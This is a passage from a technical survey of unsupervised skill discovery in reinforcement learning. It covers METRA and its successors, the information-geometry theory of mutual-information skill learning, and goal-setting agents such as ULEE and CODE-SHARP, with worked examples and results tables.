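
### Separating skills, sharing them and making them portable

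Methods from 2025 and 2026 try to improve the repertoire in different ways. Xiao and colleagues, who reward skills for keeping to separate states, calculate the reward for skill z in state s as

log [ λd_z(s) / (λd_z(s)p(z) + Σ d_z′(s)p(z′)) ],

where d_z(s) is how often skill z visits the state, the sum runs over the other skills, and λ is a weight. With λ = 1, the average of this reward is exactly the mutual information. A larger λ makes overlap less costly. If two skills visit a state equally often, the reward there is 0 with λ = 1 and 0.41 with λ = 3, compared with 0.69 in a state that only one of them visits.

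Skills confined to neighbouring cells would still earn the maximum mutual-information reward, so the method gets its breadth from a separate novelty bonus. The bonus makes skills expand until they overlap, the mutual-information reward separates them again, and the cycle repeats. METRA instead makes breadth part of the definition of a good skill.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) address duplication among skills in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. For an Ant on an open floor, running north and running east are the same behaviour turned by 90 degrees, but METRA has to learn each one separately. In their plots, METRA often produced clusters of skills that differed only slightly in direction and left other directions uncovered. Their method builds the symmetry into its networks, so that turning the state and the skill vector by 90 degrees turns the action to match. They prove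 that if the environment is symmetric, at least one optimal solution satisfies this restriction.

The symmetric agents covered more ground than METRA's with both the Ant (four seeds) and an image-based Quadruped (five seeds). But the designer has to know the symmetry in advance, and for the Quadruped the researchers repainted the floor so that its colours matched when mirrored. The method makes a skill easier to learn but doesn't add a new kind of behaviour. Chang and colleagues used only the direction-dependent part of their encoding for the Ant, because the part that ignores direction had brought little benefit.

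A more basic weakness is that METRA's skills may work only where the agent learned them. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) pretrained a METRA agent that always started from the same spot, then moved the starting point and ran the same skills. The robot no longer followed the same paths, because its policy had received the robot's position on the floor as an input and had learned to depend on it.

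GenDa gives the policy a filtered version of the state. A second encoder keeps the information about the body that the policy needs and leaves out what φ already represents, which is mostly position. GenDa also corrects outdated skill labels in stored experience. A z that took the robot north early in training may later take it east, so GenDa relabels each stored episode with the direction in which the robot moved, according to the current encoder.

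To test the skills, the researchers froze them and trained a controller to choose among them to reach random goals. The table gives the percentage of goals reached by robots that worked from states, averaged over four seeds.

| Robot | Starting point | METRA | CSF | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Fixed | 52 | 35 | 83 |
| Humanoid | Random | 4 | 8 | 68 |
| Quadruped | Fixed | 81 | 50 | 78 |
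| Quadruped | Random | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| Dog | Fixed | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Dog | Random | 0 | 0 | 53 |

Random starts make the task somewhat harder for any agent, as GenDa's drop on the Quadruped suggests. But METRA's success on that robot falls from 81% to 4%, which is hard to explain unless its skills are brittle. Coverage did not reveal the problem, since a version of GenDa without the filter covered a lot of ground in pretraining but then struggled from random starts. Park, Oh and colleagues conclude that coverage is "necessary but insufficient" for skills that scale to new tasks.

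This makes surplus skills harder to count. If an agent can run east from only one spot, the skill will look useless in a test that starts elsewhere, and removing it won't hurt the agent's performance. The same skill might be essential if it worked from more starting points.

GenDa also needed less practice. On the Humanoid with a fixed start, it reached 73% of the goals after two million steps of pretraining and 83% after ten million. With images, it depended less on the painted floor. When the researchers changed the floor to plain colours, GenDa kept 81% of its coverage, compared with 41% without the filter.

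### Broad in position, narrow in kind

METRA's coverage does reflect a real ability, because each z takes the robot in a particular direction rather than just making it wander over the floor. The agent can head for a goal g without further training by setting z to the direction from φ(s) to φ(g), and a controller can use the skills for several other tasks. But the skills lack variety in how the robot moves.

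Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Periodic Skill Discovery*, say that earlier methods learn where to go but not how to behave. METRA strongly favours fast movement, because a faster robot gets further in the same number of steps. Its objective gives the robot no added reward for learning a slow walk in a direction in which it can already run. But a robot carrying a full cup may need the slow walk more than it needs another direction.

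Their alternative rewards the agent for moving in regular cycles. The encoder places states on a circle, with states L steps apart on opposite sides, and the agent earns reward for moving around the circle at the right speed, so it returns to a similar state every 2L steps. During training, the method widens the range of L whenever the robot has mastered the current limits. Combining these skills with METRA's gave a more varied repertoire than either method alone. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* controls speed differently, by rewarding the agent for matching its encoded step to z instead of making that step as long as possible.

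*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) explains why repeated movement is particularly difficult for METRA. If the state describes only the body's posture, each full stride returns a walking robot to the state it started from, so METRA's reward for the stride is zero. Adding the robot's position to the state restores the reward, but the encoder then mainly encodes position and the policy neglects everything else.

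On a simulated human body with 69 controllable degrees of freedom, Rho and colleagues found that METRA moved the arms, legs, torso and head independently and without any structure. Wide exploration evidently does not lead to useful behaviour on every body. DIAYN produced no meaningful behaviour either, but they still built their own method on its reward because that reward can stay high for a recognisable stride however often the agent repeats it. They added recorded human movements as a guide.

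The bias towards large movements also matters for robot arms. Park, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective, taken from METRA, hinders the small, precise movements needed to handle objects. METRA can learn more than running when the skill vector has more room. With sixteen separate skills, the half-cheetah also learned a backflip and a static posture. This objective therefore allows broader skills, but the agent learns them only after it has represented the changes that take the most steps.

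Greater coverage therefore makes an agent more capable mainly at tasks that involve getting somewhere. An Ant with a two-number skill vector can run in any direction, so it has an unlimited number of skills if each direction counts as one. It needs many of those directions to reach goals all over the floor, but if its only task is to run, one is enough and the rest are surplus. If the task is to jump, it may have no suitable skill.

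An agent might avoid some of this surplus by learning its skills during the task. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), an agent called Wayfarer learns new skills from experience shaped by the choices it makes in pursuing the task. Such an agent has less reason to practise running in directions that the task never requires, but it starts its first task without any learned skills.

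## How many useful skills a mutual-information learner can acquire

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can maximise mutual information perfectly and still lack the skill a task needs, like the Ant that runs but cannot jump.

They describe each behaviour by the share of time the agent spends in each state. For any task whose reward depends only on the state, at least one of a limited set of extreme behaviours is optimal. A mutual-information learner acquires only extreme behaviours, so each of its skills is optimal for some possible task. But it acquires only those that differ most from its average behaviour, normally no more of them than there are states, and it can miss others that a task needs. Its average behaviour is still the best starting point for an unknown task if the agent can adapt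 in an idealised way.

### Behaviours as points in a shape

The share of time a policy spends in state s is its state occupancy,

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pₜ(s),

where Pₜ(s) is the probability of being in s at step t and γ is the discount factor. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Multiplying each state's share by its reward and adding up the results gives Σ ρ(s) r(s), which is the expected return times 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same on every task with a state-based reward.

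Suppose a robot moves between a dock, a kitchen and an office. It has three actions, and each leads to the three rooms with fixed probabilities, wherever the robot is. The probabilities come from an example in *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which uses numbered states instead of rooms. The table gives the robot's occupancy of each room when it always takes the same action, counting from its first move.

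| Action | Dock | Kitchen | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock action | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen action | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Office action | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A robot that divides its time between actions gets a mixture of these rows. Splitting its time equally between the kitchen and office actions gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Plotted as points, the three rows are the corners of a triangle, and the robot can achieve every occupancy in the triangle, including its edges, and none outside it. For example, it cannot spend all its time in the kitchen.

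With more states, the triangle becomes a polytope, a shape in many dimensions with flat sides and corners. It has no dents because an agent can mix any two policies by tossing a coin at the start of each episode. A single policy that looks only at the current state can achieve the same occupancy as the coin toss.

For every state-based reward, at least one corner is an optimal policy. Suppose the reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The dock, kitchen and office actions then score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, and any mixture of them scores the corresponding weighted average, which cannot exceed 0.7. If the robot instead earns 1 in either the kitchen or the office, the kitchen and office actions tie at 0.8, and so do all mixtures of the two. Each corner is also optimal for some reward. A repertoire with one policy for every corner would therefore contain an optimal policy for every task with a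 state-based reward, and Eysenbach and colleagues call the search for the smallest such repertoire the vertex discovery problem.

### Which corners the learner chooses

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [ p(s) / q(s) ].

In Eysenbach and colleagues' model, the learner can give any probability to any policy, and its skills are the policies with a probability above zero. Mutual information is the average, over skills, of the divergence between each skill's state occupancy and the average occupancy of all the skills. This divergence is zero if the two occupancies are identical, and it grows as the skill spends more of its time in states that are rare in the average.

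Every skill must then be a corner. If the learner gave some probability to a mixture of corners, it could increase the mutual information by moving that probability to the corners themselves, because the average occupancy would stay the same and the skills would be further from it. So every learned skill is optimal for some reward. This is a weak guarantee, since someone could write a reward for almost any odd behaviour. For example, a Walker that holds one leg in the air may be optimal for a reward given only for that pose.

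All the skills must also be equally far from the average. If one were further away, the learner could increase the mutual information by choosing it more often, which would pull the average towards it until the distances matched. In the three rooms, the learner chooses the kitchen and office actions with probability one half each. The average is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and both skills are 0.253 nats from it. The dock action is only 0.105 nats away, so the learner never chooses it and ends up with two skills, although the triangle has three corners.

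The equal distances limit the number of skills. With |S| states, the average occupancy has |S| − 1 free numbers, because the shares must add up to 1. The common distance brings the number of unknowns to |S|. Each skill adds an equation that sets its divergence from the average equal to the common distance. Once the learner has |S| skills, the equations fix all the unknowns, and another corner could satisfy its own equation only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues rule out such coincidences with a regularity condition, under which the learner acquires at most |S| distinct skills. For three states, the condition resembles the rule that three points fix a circle and a fourth point rarely lies on it.

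The polytope can have many more corners than the learner can acquire skills. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so |A| actions allow |A|^|S| such policies, and each may produce a separate corner. With 10 states and 4 actions, the learner acquires at most 10 skills, while the polytope has up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 corners.

Both numbers are upper bounds, and the gap between them may be much smaller in a given environment. The three rooms allow 3³ = 27 deterministic policies, but only 3 of them are corners, and the learner acquires 2 of the 3 possible skills. Ignoring the steps taken to reach each cell, the hundred-cell grid from earlier has 100 corners, each a policy that settles in one cell. An unrestricted learner would acquire all 100.

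For a robot, the limit on the number of skills is also too loose to matter. Even a coarse division of Walker's states gives a limit of 10²⁴, far more than DIAYN's 16 skills. The bound therefore doesn't explain why early skill learners acquired so few skills. The more relevant result is that the objective can favour some corners and ignore others, however many skills the designer allows.

### When a copy is worth more than a new skill

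DIAYN fixes the number of skills and makes them equally likely. Suppose the robot in the three rooms has three such skills. The mutual information would be 0.191 nats if it learned all three actions, but 0.228 if it learned the kitchen action twice and the office action once. Maximizing mutual information would therefore give the robot a second copy of the kitchen action instead of the only skill that suits a task at the dock. With four skills, learning the kitchen and office actions twice each would raise the mutual information to its maximum of 0.253, so the fourth skill would also be a copy.

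Yang and colleagues construct a similar case with five corners, four of which are equally far from the average. A learner with four equally likely skills could assign one to each of these four corners, but it maximizes mutual information only by putting two skills on one corner and two on another. Making skills equally likely therefore doesn't ensure that they differ.

Because of these copies, a robot can have more skills than it needs and still lack a useful one. Suppose it has learned the kitchen action twice and the office action once, and its two tasks are to spend time in the kitchen and to spend time at the dock. If it can only choose among its skills, its best scores are 0.7 in the kitchen and 0.2 at the dock. It would score the same with only one copy of the kitchen action, so two of its three skills are surplus. Yet the dock action, which it never learned, would have doubled its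 dock score to 0.4. The number of surplus skills therefore doesn't tell us whether an agent has the skills it needs, and asking for more skills may only add to the surplus.

Eysenbach and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first is to measure the information that skills carry about both states and actions. By the same reasoning, this raises the limit to |S| × |A|, or 40 skills for 10 states and 4 actions. But in an example with three states and four actions, the learner still found only three of six corners, no more than with states alone. The second is to train one skill for every state-action pair, with a reward for that pair alone. In a three-state example, none of these skills was optimal for a task that rewarded being in either of two states, because each was trained to repeat its own state-action pair.

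### The average as a starting point

The positive result concerns an agent that starts from the average of its skills and then adapts. Let ρ be the occupancy it starts from, ρ* the occupancy it ends with, and ρ⁺ the best achievable occupancy for the task. The adaptation objective is

cost(ρ, r) = min over ρ* of [ Σ ρ⁺(s) r(s) − Σ ρ*(s) r(s) + KL(ρ*‖ρ) ].

The first two terms together are the regret, which is the reward the agent still misses after adapting. The last term penalizes moving away from the starting point. The agent chooses ρ* to minimize the total, so it may stop short of the best behaviour if the penalty for reaching it outweighs the extra reward.

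The theorem covers the worst case, in which an adversary picks the reward after seeing the starting point ρ. The agent can always move all the way to ρ⁺, which leaves no regret, so the sum of regret and KL divergence from the starting point is at most KL(ρ⁺‖ρ). For any ρ⁺, the adversary can make the sum at least this large by setting the reward to log [ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)]. The worst-case sum is therefore the divergence of the furthest corner from the starting point.

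The best starting point is the one that minimises the distance to its furthest corner. An older result in information theory shows that this point is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information. As the learner pushes its skills apart, their average moves to the centre. The distance from there to the furthest corner equals the mutual information.

In the three rooms, an agent's worst-case cost is 0.253 if it starts from the average and 0.345 if it starts from the dock action. Starting from the kitchen action raises it to 1.168 because the office action is so different.

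This changes which skills are surplus. If the robot can only choose among its skills, the office action is no use for a task at the dock. But if it starts from the average of its skills, removing the office action leaves only the kitchen action and raises the limit on the penalty for reaching the dock action from 0.105 to 0.353. The office action helps by keeping the average near the centre, even though the robot never needs to perform it.

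However, the adaptation step is far from what real agents do. It is equivalent to one exact step of natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a change by its effect on a distribution, here the distribution of states. A real agent changes the weights of its policy and has to discover by trial how each change affects the states it visits. The theorem assumes that the agent already knows this, and does not count the data it would have to collect. Eysenbach and colleagues call the model "somewhat unrealistic and idealized" and suggest designing pretraining for more realistic adaptation.

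### What the theory leaves out

The analysis assumes discrete states and ignores errors from approximating functions with neural networks. It also treats the policy's weights and the skill vector as a single object, so each skill can have its own weights. In practice, all skills share one network, which may be unable to produce some occupancies. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this could create holes in the polytope or split it in two, and they leave open whether practical methods learn fewer distinct skills as a result. The restriction to state-based rewards is less serious, because the state can include the previous action.

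The theory also covers only a single environment with fixed dynamics, which hides another possible gap in the repertoire. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, study agents that do not know which of several environments they are in. In a five-state example, only one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. An agent with any set of skills that is optimal under DIAYN's full objective, which includes a bonus for random actions, learns the fact with a probability of at most one half. The result applies to exact optima in the worst of the possible environments, not to trained networks. It suggests that an agent can fail to learn a skill for gathering information even if many tasks depend on that information.

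### Later theory

Yang and colleagues drop the regularity condition. More than |S| corners can then be equally far from the average, so the learner may have more than |S| distinct skills. But some set of at most |S| corners is always enough to reach the maximum, so the learner never needs more skills than there are states to maximize mutual information. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish between the sets that reach the maximum, even if one contains two nearly identical skills and another contains three very different ones.

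Yang and colleagues also change the starting point to one of the learned skills, as in most practical methods. They measure the divergence between the best behaviour for a task and the nearest skill, and take the worst case over tasks. In the three rooms, the worst case is the task at the dock, where either learned skill is 0.345 nats away. To reduce this divergence, they propose LSEPIN, which measures how much the state reveals about whether a particular skill is running and takes the lowest value among the skills. A near-copy of another skill scores poorly because an observer can't tell the two apart. The support for LSEPIN is limited because raising it only lowers an upper bound on the worst-case divergence, and even this requires assumptions about how far the tasks are from the average.

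LSEPIN doesn't help with corners that are too close to the average, such as the dock action. Yang and colleagues prove that mutual information cannot find these corners even with an unlimited number of skills. Their alternative adds up the Wasserstein distances between every pair of skills, so a skill no longer has to be as far from the average as the others. In the three rooms, this objective can find all three actions. It may still produce copies elsewhere. In one example with four corners, two skills that were further apart left the agent with higher adaptation costs.

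Another procedure, PWSEP, learns one skill at a time. Each new skill has to be as far as possible from anything the agent could achieve by mixing the skills it already has. Yang and colleagues prove that each round finds a new corner, so the procedure solves the vertex discovery problem in as many rounds as there are corners. They credit the first finite solution to *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022), in which the agent learns a set of policies that it can combine into an optimal policy for any task whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. According to Yang and colleagues, this set may include behaviours between corners and so be larger than necessary.

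A complete set of skills prevents a shortage but can include far more skills than later tasks need. With 10 states and 4 actions, PWSEP might need 1,048,576 rounds, each of which trains a new policy. If the agent then faced four tasks, at least 1,048,572 of these skills would go unused. Restricting the tasks to rewards built from a few features can reduce the number of skills, but the designer then has to know something about the tasks in advance.

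An agent can also prepare for the average task instead of the worst one. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) shows how to train an agent to maximise its expected score over a broad distribution of rewards. The skill vector is too short to describe every reward exactly, so many rewards have to share a skill, and the best shared skill is the optimal policy for their average. Every skill is therefore optimal for some particular reward, as in Eysenbach and colleagues' theory, and uncertainty about the task doesn't lead to cautious, all-purpose behaviour.

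The learned behavior can be very narrow. Suppose an agent can reach any state and stay there, future rewards are barely discounted, rewards come from a normal distribution, and the agent's skill vector has only one number. Its best strategy is then to compare the rewards at two states and go to the better one. On the hundred-cell grid, it would ignore the other 98 cells. Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of reward types, such as single goals and rewards spread over many states, but it is still unclear how much this helps.

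Averaging over tasks can also make a missing skill look less serious. If the rewards in the three rooms are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the dock action is the best choice for one task in six. An agent that picks the better of the kitchen and office actions still earns 93% as much on average as one that can choose among all three. The loss is small with three corners, but it could be much larger in an environment with a million corners and ten skills.

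## Agents rewarded for reaching goals they set themselves

The robot in the three rooms never learned its dock action because the mutual information objective did not reward it for doing so. An agent that sets its own goals could choose to practise at the dock until it stopped improving. Competence here means success at a goal, so the skills the agent learns depend on which goals it can represent, which of them it picks, and when it switches to another.

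### The goal loop

Roboticists developed this approach long before the 2021 benchmark. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) traces it to work by Baranes and Oudeyer in 2009. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, give it a general form. In their experiments, the loop runs roughly as follows:

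1. The agent observes its situation and chooses a goal.
2. It finds the past movement whose result came closest to that goal, and varies it slightly.
3. It carries out the movement and records the result.
4. It scores the result against the goal and compares the score with an earlier attempt at a similar goal. The difference is its progress.
5. It stores the movement and the result, then chooses the next goal, favouring the kinds of goal on which it has been making the most progress.

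The score is the negative of the distance between the goal and the result, divided by the largest possible distance. The agent uses progress only to guide its choice of goals, whereas the intrinsic rewards of DIAYN and RND train the movements themselves.

Failed attempts are also useful, because the agent can score any stored result against any goal. A robot that pushes a ball left while trying to push it right makes no progress on its goal, but it learns how to push the ball left.

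Forestier and colleagues tested the loop on a real robot arm facing two joysticks. The right joystick steered a second robot, which could hit a tennis ball, and the ball's movement set off a light and a sound. The left joystick controlled nothing. The agent could also set goals for eight objects it could not affect, two of which moved at random. Each agent made 5,000 attempts, which took about ten hours.

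One agent set goals only for the ball, as an engineer who cared only about the ball might have wanted. It never learned to work the joysticks, so it explored no better than an agent that moved at random. The agents that set goals for all the objects did much better, and only they discovered the light and the sound.

When an agent was aiming at goals for the left joystick, it touched the right one in about 5% of its attempts, but it almost never did so when it was aiming at goals for the hand alone or moving at random. Once it could move the right joystick, it moved the second robot in about 15% of its attempts at goals for that joystick. If the later tasks concern only the ball, moving the left joystick is a surplus skill, but practising it led the agent to the right joystick, which it did need.

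The experiment gives less support to the progress reward. Agents that picked goals at random explored about as well as agents that picked them based on progress, even though more than half of the available objects were ones they could not control. With three runs of each, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having many kinds of goal and a shared memory. The progress reward kept agents away from objects they had not yet learned to move, which might matter more in a world with thousands of unreachable goals.

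### Opponents as a source of harder goals

An agent rewarded for its own progress stops earning reward once it has mastered every goal on the designer's list, but an opponent can keep making the problem harder. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders got a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

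The teams went through six stages. At first they ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in over a ramp, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the play area, which the researchers expected to be the last stage. After 380 million games in all, the seekers had also learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

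Baker and colleagues treated hide-and-seek as pretraining, although it isn't strictly unsupervised because the game supplies a reward. They fine-tuned the agents on tests of abilities such as navigation, construction and remembering objects that are out of sight, and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents pretrained with count-based exploration. On several tests the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or finished with a higher score, but the differences were "not drastic". Baker and colleagues infer that much of what the agents had learned was entangled and hard to fine-tune.

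The skills themselves help explain the modest transfer. Agents can ride a box because the simulator lets them push themselves along while standing on a box they are holding. A seeker needs this skill against hiders who lock up their ramps, but probably nowhere else. Competition made each new skill useful against the opponent at the time, but not necessarily for a later task.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

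Pappalardo's method, ULEE, uses an opponent to find goals for the agent, without having the two play a game. The opponent, called the goal-search policy, searches for goals that are hard for the policy that will be used on the later tasks. A third network, the difficulty predictor, estimates how hard each goal is, so the agent doesn't have to attempt all of them.

In each new environment, the goal-search policy first explores for two episodes of 256 steps. Every fifteenth state becomes a candidate goal, which gives about 34 candidates. ULEE discards those with a predicted difficulty below 0.1 or above 0.9 and draws one of the rest at random. If none qualifies, it draws from all the candidates. The second policy then tries to reach the chosen goal over a "lifetime" of twenty full-length episodes, or more if it succeeds early in some of them. Its results train the difficulty predictor. Finally,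 the goal-search policy trains for three more episodes, with a reward at each step equal to the predicted difficulty of its current state.

The upper limit of 0.9 restrains the goal-search policy, which would otherwise do best by finding states that the other policy can never reproduce. The other policy would then never succeed, so it would get no reward to learn from.

What sets ULEE apart from earlier methods of this type is when it measures difficulty:

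d(g) = 1 − (successes in the last K episodes) / K,

where K is 5. Suppose the agent fails at a goal in its first fifteen episodes, works out what to do, and succeeds in four of the last five. The difficulty is 0.2. Most earlier methods would have measured the agent's success without giving it time to adapt. They would have put the difficulty of this goal close to 1 and dropped it as hopeless. ULEE keeps goals that the agent can reach only after some exploration, which resemble the tasks it will face later.

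The policy also has to discover its goal from what it sees, its last action and any reward that followed, since it is given no description of the goal. Its memory carries over between episodes, so it can explore in early episodes and then repeat what worked. Exploring early helps because the policy is trained to maximise reward over the whole lifetime. The agent adapts to new tasks in this way, without any change to its weights.

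Such an agent has no skill vector. Its behaviours are spread through one network and depend on what has happened so far, so researchers cannot remove a single skill to see whether the agent needed it. They can only compare how well the agent performs on different sets of tasks.

### Tests on held-out tasks

Pappalardo tested ULEE in small grid worlds of four or six rooms, where the agent sees only the 25 squares around it. A task might be to hold a certain object or to put one object beside another. In two of the three benchmarks, the agent may first have to create an object by triggering a rule, for example by placing a ball next to a pyramid so that the two become a key. Each benchmark draws on a million combinations of goal, rules and objects, a tenth of which were set aside for testing.

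After 20 episodes in a new world, the ULEE agent had reached more than twice as many of the held-out goals as a DIAYN agent on all three benchmarks. Over 30 episodes, its average return rose steadily, to as much as three times its starting level. Longer pretraining also helped ULEE, up to the 5-billion-step limit, while DIAYN improved at first and then stalled or got worse. This fits how the two agents are rewarded. DIAYN had ten skills here, so its agent can earn no more reward once a discriminator can tell them apart, whereas a ULEE agent gets harder goals when it masters its current ones.

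ULEE's agent sets its own goals and also trains to adapt from memory, whereas the DIAYN agent only picks its best skill, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of either difference. Variants of ULEE help to separate them. When a randomly acting policy proposed the goals, the agent could still adapt from memory, but it improved only in the early episodes. Measuring a goal's difficulty after adaptation, instead of on fresh attempts, made little difference on the easiest benchmark and more on the harder ones. The choice of goals therefore accounts for much of the result.

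Still, the agent's main problem was a shortage of skills. On two of the three benchmarks, it earned no return on 60% of the held-out tasks. Pappalardo also trained agents on a fixed set of 2,048 of these tasks for up to a billion further steps. ULEE's agents outperformed the others throughout, but failed to solve more than a fifth of the tasks on the two harder benchmarks.

### How the description of a goal shapes the surplus

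A goal in ULEE describes a state, and the designer decides what the description includes. Pappalardo tried two kinds of goal. An object-count goal specifies how many of each kind of object should be on the grid, such as two red balls and one key. A grid-configuration goal specifies the position of the agent and the exact contents of every square.

The table shows average returns on some standard grid tasks with unfamiliar layouts after 20 episodes of adaptation. For DIAYN, the description determines the discriminator's input.

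| Task | Random actions | DIAYN, object counts | DIAYN, grid configuration | ULEE, object counts | ULEE, grid configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| UnlockPickUp | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| BlockedUnlockPickUp | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Empty-16x16 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| EmptyRandom-16x16 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
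| MemoryS16 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With object-count goals, the ULEE agent learned to unlock doors and pick things up. With grid-configuration goals, it scored no better than random actions on the three unlocking tasks, but it was better at crossing an empty room than with object-count goals. This is probably because walking doesn't change object counts, so an agent with object-count goals is never rewarded just for reaching a particular square. With grid-configuration goals, almost every step leads to a new goal, and the few states with an open door are far outnumbered by the thousands that differ only in where the agent is standing.

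Many of these averages come from four runs with very different results. The two ULEE scores on Empty-16x16 have standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.36, so the gap between them could be partly due to chance, but the gap on Unlock is far too large for that.

If the later tasks all take place in empty rooms, the first agent doesn't need its skill with locks and hasn't learned enough about walking. If they all involve locked doors, the second agent's practice at reaching exact positions is of little use, and it lacks skill with locks. The designer determines these surpluses and shortages by choosing a description before pretraining begins, which in effect means guessing what the later tasks will be about.

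The pretraining reward also matters, but more for some tasks than others. DIAYN with grid configurations has the highest average on both empty-room tasks, so the description may matter more than the method for moving around. But DIAYN failed at unlocking with either description.

Further training can also make up for a poor guess about which goals to use. In another experiment on one benchmark, Pappalardo continued training the agents on a large set of ordinary tasks with their own rewards. The agent with object-count goals was ahead early on, but the difference was negligible after 5 billion steps.

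### Goals the agent has to come across first

No matter how the designer describes goals, ULEE can only propose states that its goal-search policy has visited. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of what an agent can learn from such goals. In each of its 51 tasks, a simulated robot has to build a structure from cubes. In the task-free version, the agent first plays with the cubes without being given a structure to build. It then has to build structures on request, using a policy that takes the cubes' target positions as input.

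They tried four methods on twelve of the simplest tasks. Two of them, MEGA and SFL, are mainly rules for choosing goals from the states an agent has visited. MEGA favours states the agent has seldom visited, while SFL favours goals with the most variable results. If the agent reaches a goal with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. SFL therefore concentrates on goals the agent reaches about half the time, whereas ULEE treats all goals between its two limits alike.

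MEGA solved both single-cube tasks, made some progress with two cubes, and had negligible success with three. A robot that has never stacked three cubes cannot pick such a stack as a goal, and it is unlikely to build one by accident. Ghugare and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the difficulty of the tasks and call for new algorithms.

A 2026 revision of the benchmark adds tests of GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, language models that have already learned a great deal from human text. These agents did know which structure to build, and they could use ready-made commands for picking up and placing a cube. The better versions solved over 90% of the easy tasks on average, but the best solved only two of the 27 hard ones. Each model was run once per task, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

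One task the agents failed was to balance two cubes side by side on top of a third, which is possible only if the bottom cube is turned by about 45 degrees. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 kept placing the top cubes directly on their targets, saw them fall, and concluded that the structure couldn't stand. Ghugare and colleagues observe that the agents rarely tried something just to see what would happen. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studies this kind of exploration separately. The researchers place a language-model agent called Eko in an unfamiliar world and watch whether it invents tasks or plays without being asked. They then use held-out goals to test what the activity has taught it.

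### Goals written by a language model

A language model can also propose goals for another agent to learn, including goals it has never come near. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) has a language model read the source code of a game and write each goal as a short program. The program contains a test for success and a list of conditions, each paired with an earlier skill that can bring it about. To craft a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent needs wood, stone and a crafting table nearby. If it has no stone, the program passes control to the skill for mining stone, which may pass control to the skill for making a wooden pickaxe. The agent always works on the first missing item and gets a reward for each one it completes. It has to learn only the last step of a new skill, because its older skills take it to that step.

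The loop has the same parts as in the robot experiment, except that a language model replaces the designer's list. The language model proposes ten skills, writes them as programs and selects up to two. A copy of the agent then trains on the selected skills. If its success rate on a skill rises by more than five percentage points, the skill joins the archive. Otherwise, the skill goes on a list of failures that the language model receives the next time. The language model also rewrites skills that work badly.

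The reward for completing a skill is roughly 1 divided by the agent's success rate, up to a maximum of 10. For example, the reward is 5 for a skill that succeeds one time in five and 1 for a skill that always succeeds. Unlike a pure progress reward, this reward never falls to zero, so the agent still has a reason to practise skills it has mastered.

In the longest run, the agent played Craftax-Extended, a two-dimensional game of survival, crafting and dungeons, for 2 billion steps. It acquired about 90 skills on average, some of them not obvious. In the dark mines, for example, it learned to walk to the edge of the lit area, then built on that skill by learning to place a torch there. It explored the mines by repeating the two skills.

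Bornemann and colleagues then set four tasks of up to eleven stages each. For each task, a language model wrote a program that called the agent's skills in order, and the agent did no further training. The comparison agents trained on rewards from the game or from the tasks themselves. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the success rates at all the stages.

| Task | CODE-SHARP, no training on the task | Trained on the game's rewards, then fine-tuned | Trained on the task alone |
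|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 66.5 | 58.1 | 5.3 |
| Dungeon | 87.4 | 77.1 | 38.2 |
| Mines | 35.6 | 39.2 | 4.7 |
| Navigation | 12.7 | 17.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 50.5 | 47.9 | 12.2 |

The first two averages are too close to rank, since the 95% interval for CODE-SHARP on Crafting alone runs from 48 to 80. The agents that trained only on the task did much worse. They had the same 2 billion steps but rarely got past the early stages, so they seldom saw the rewards for the later ones. Like the much smaller experiment with the ball and the joysticks, this result shows that an agent can fail at a hard task because it practises nothing else.

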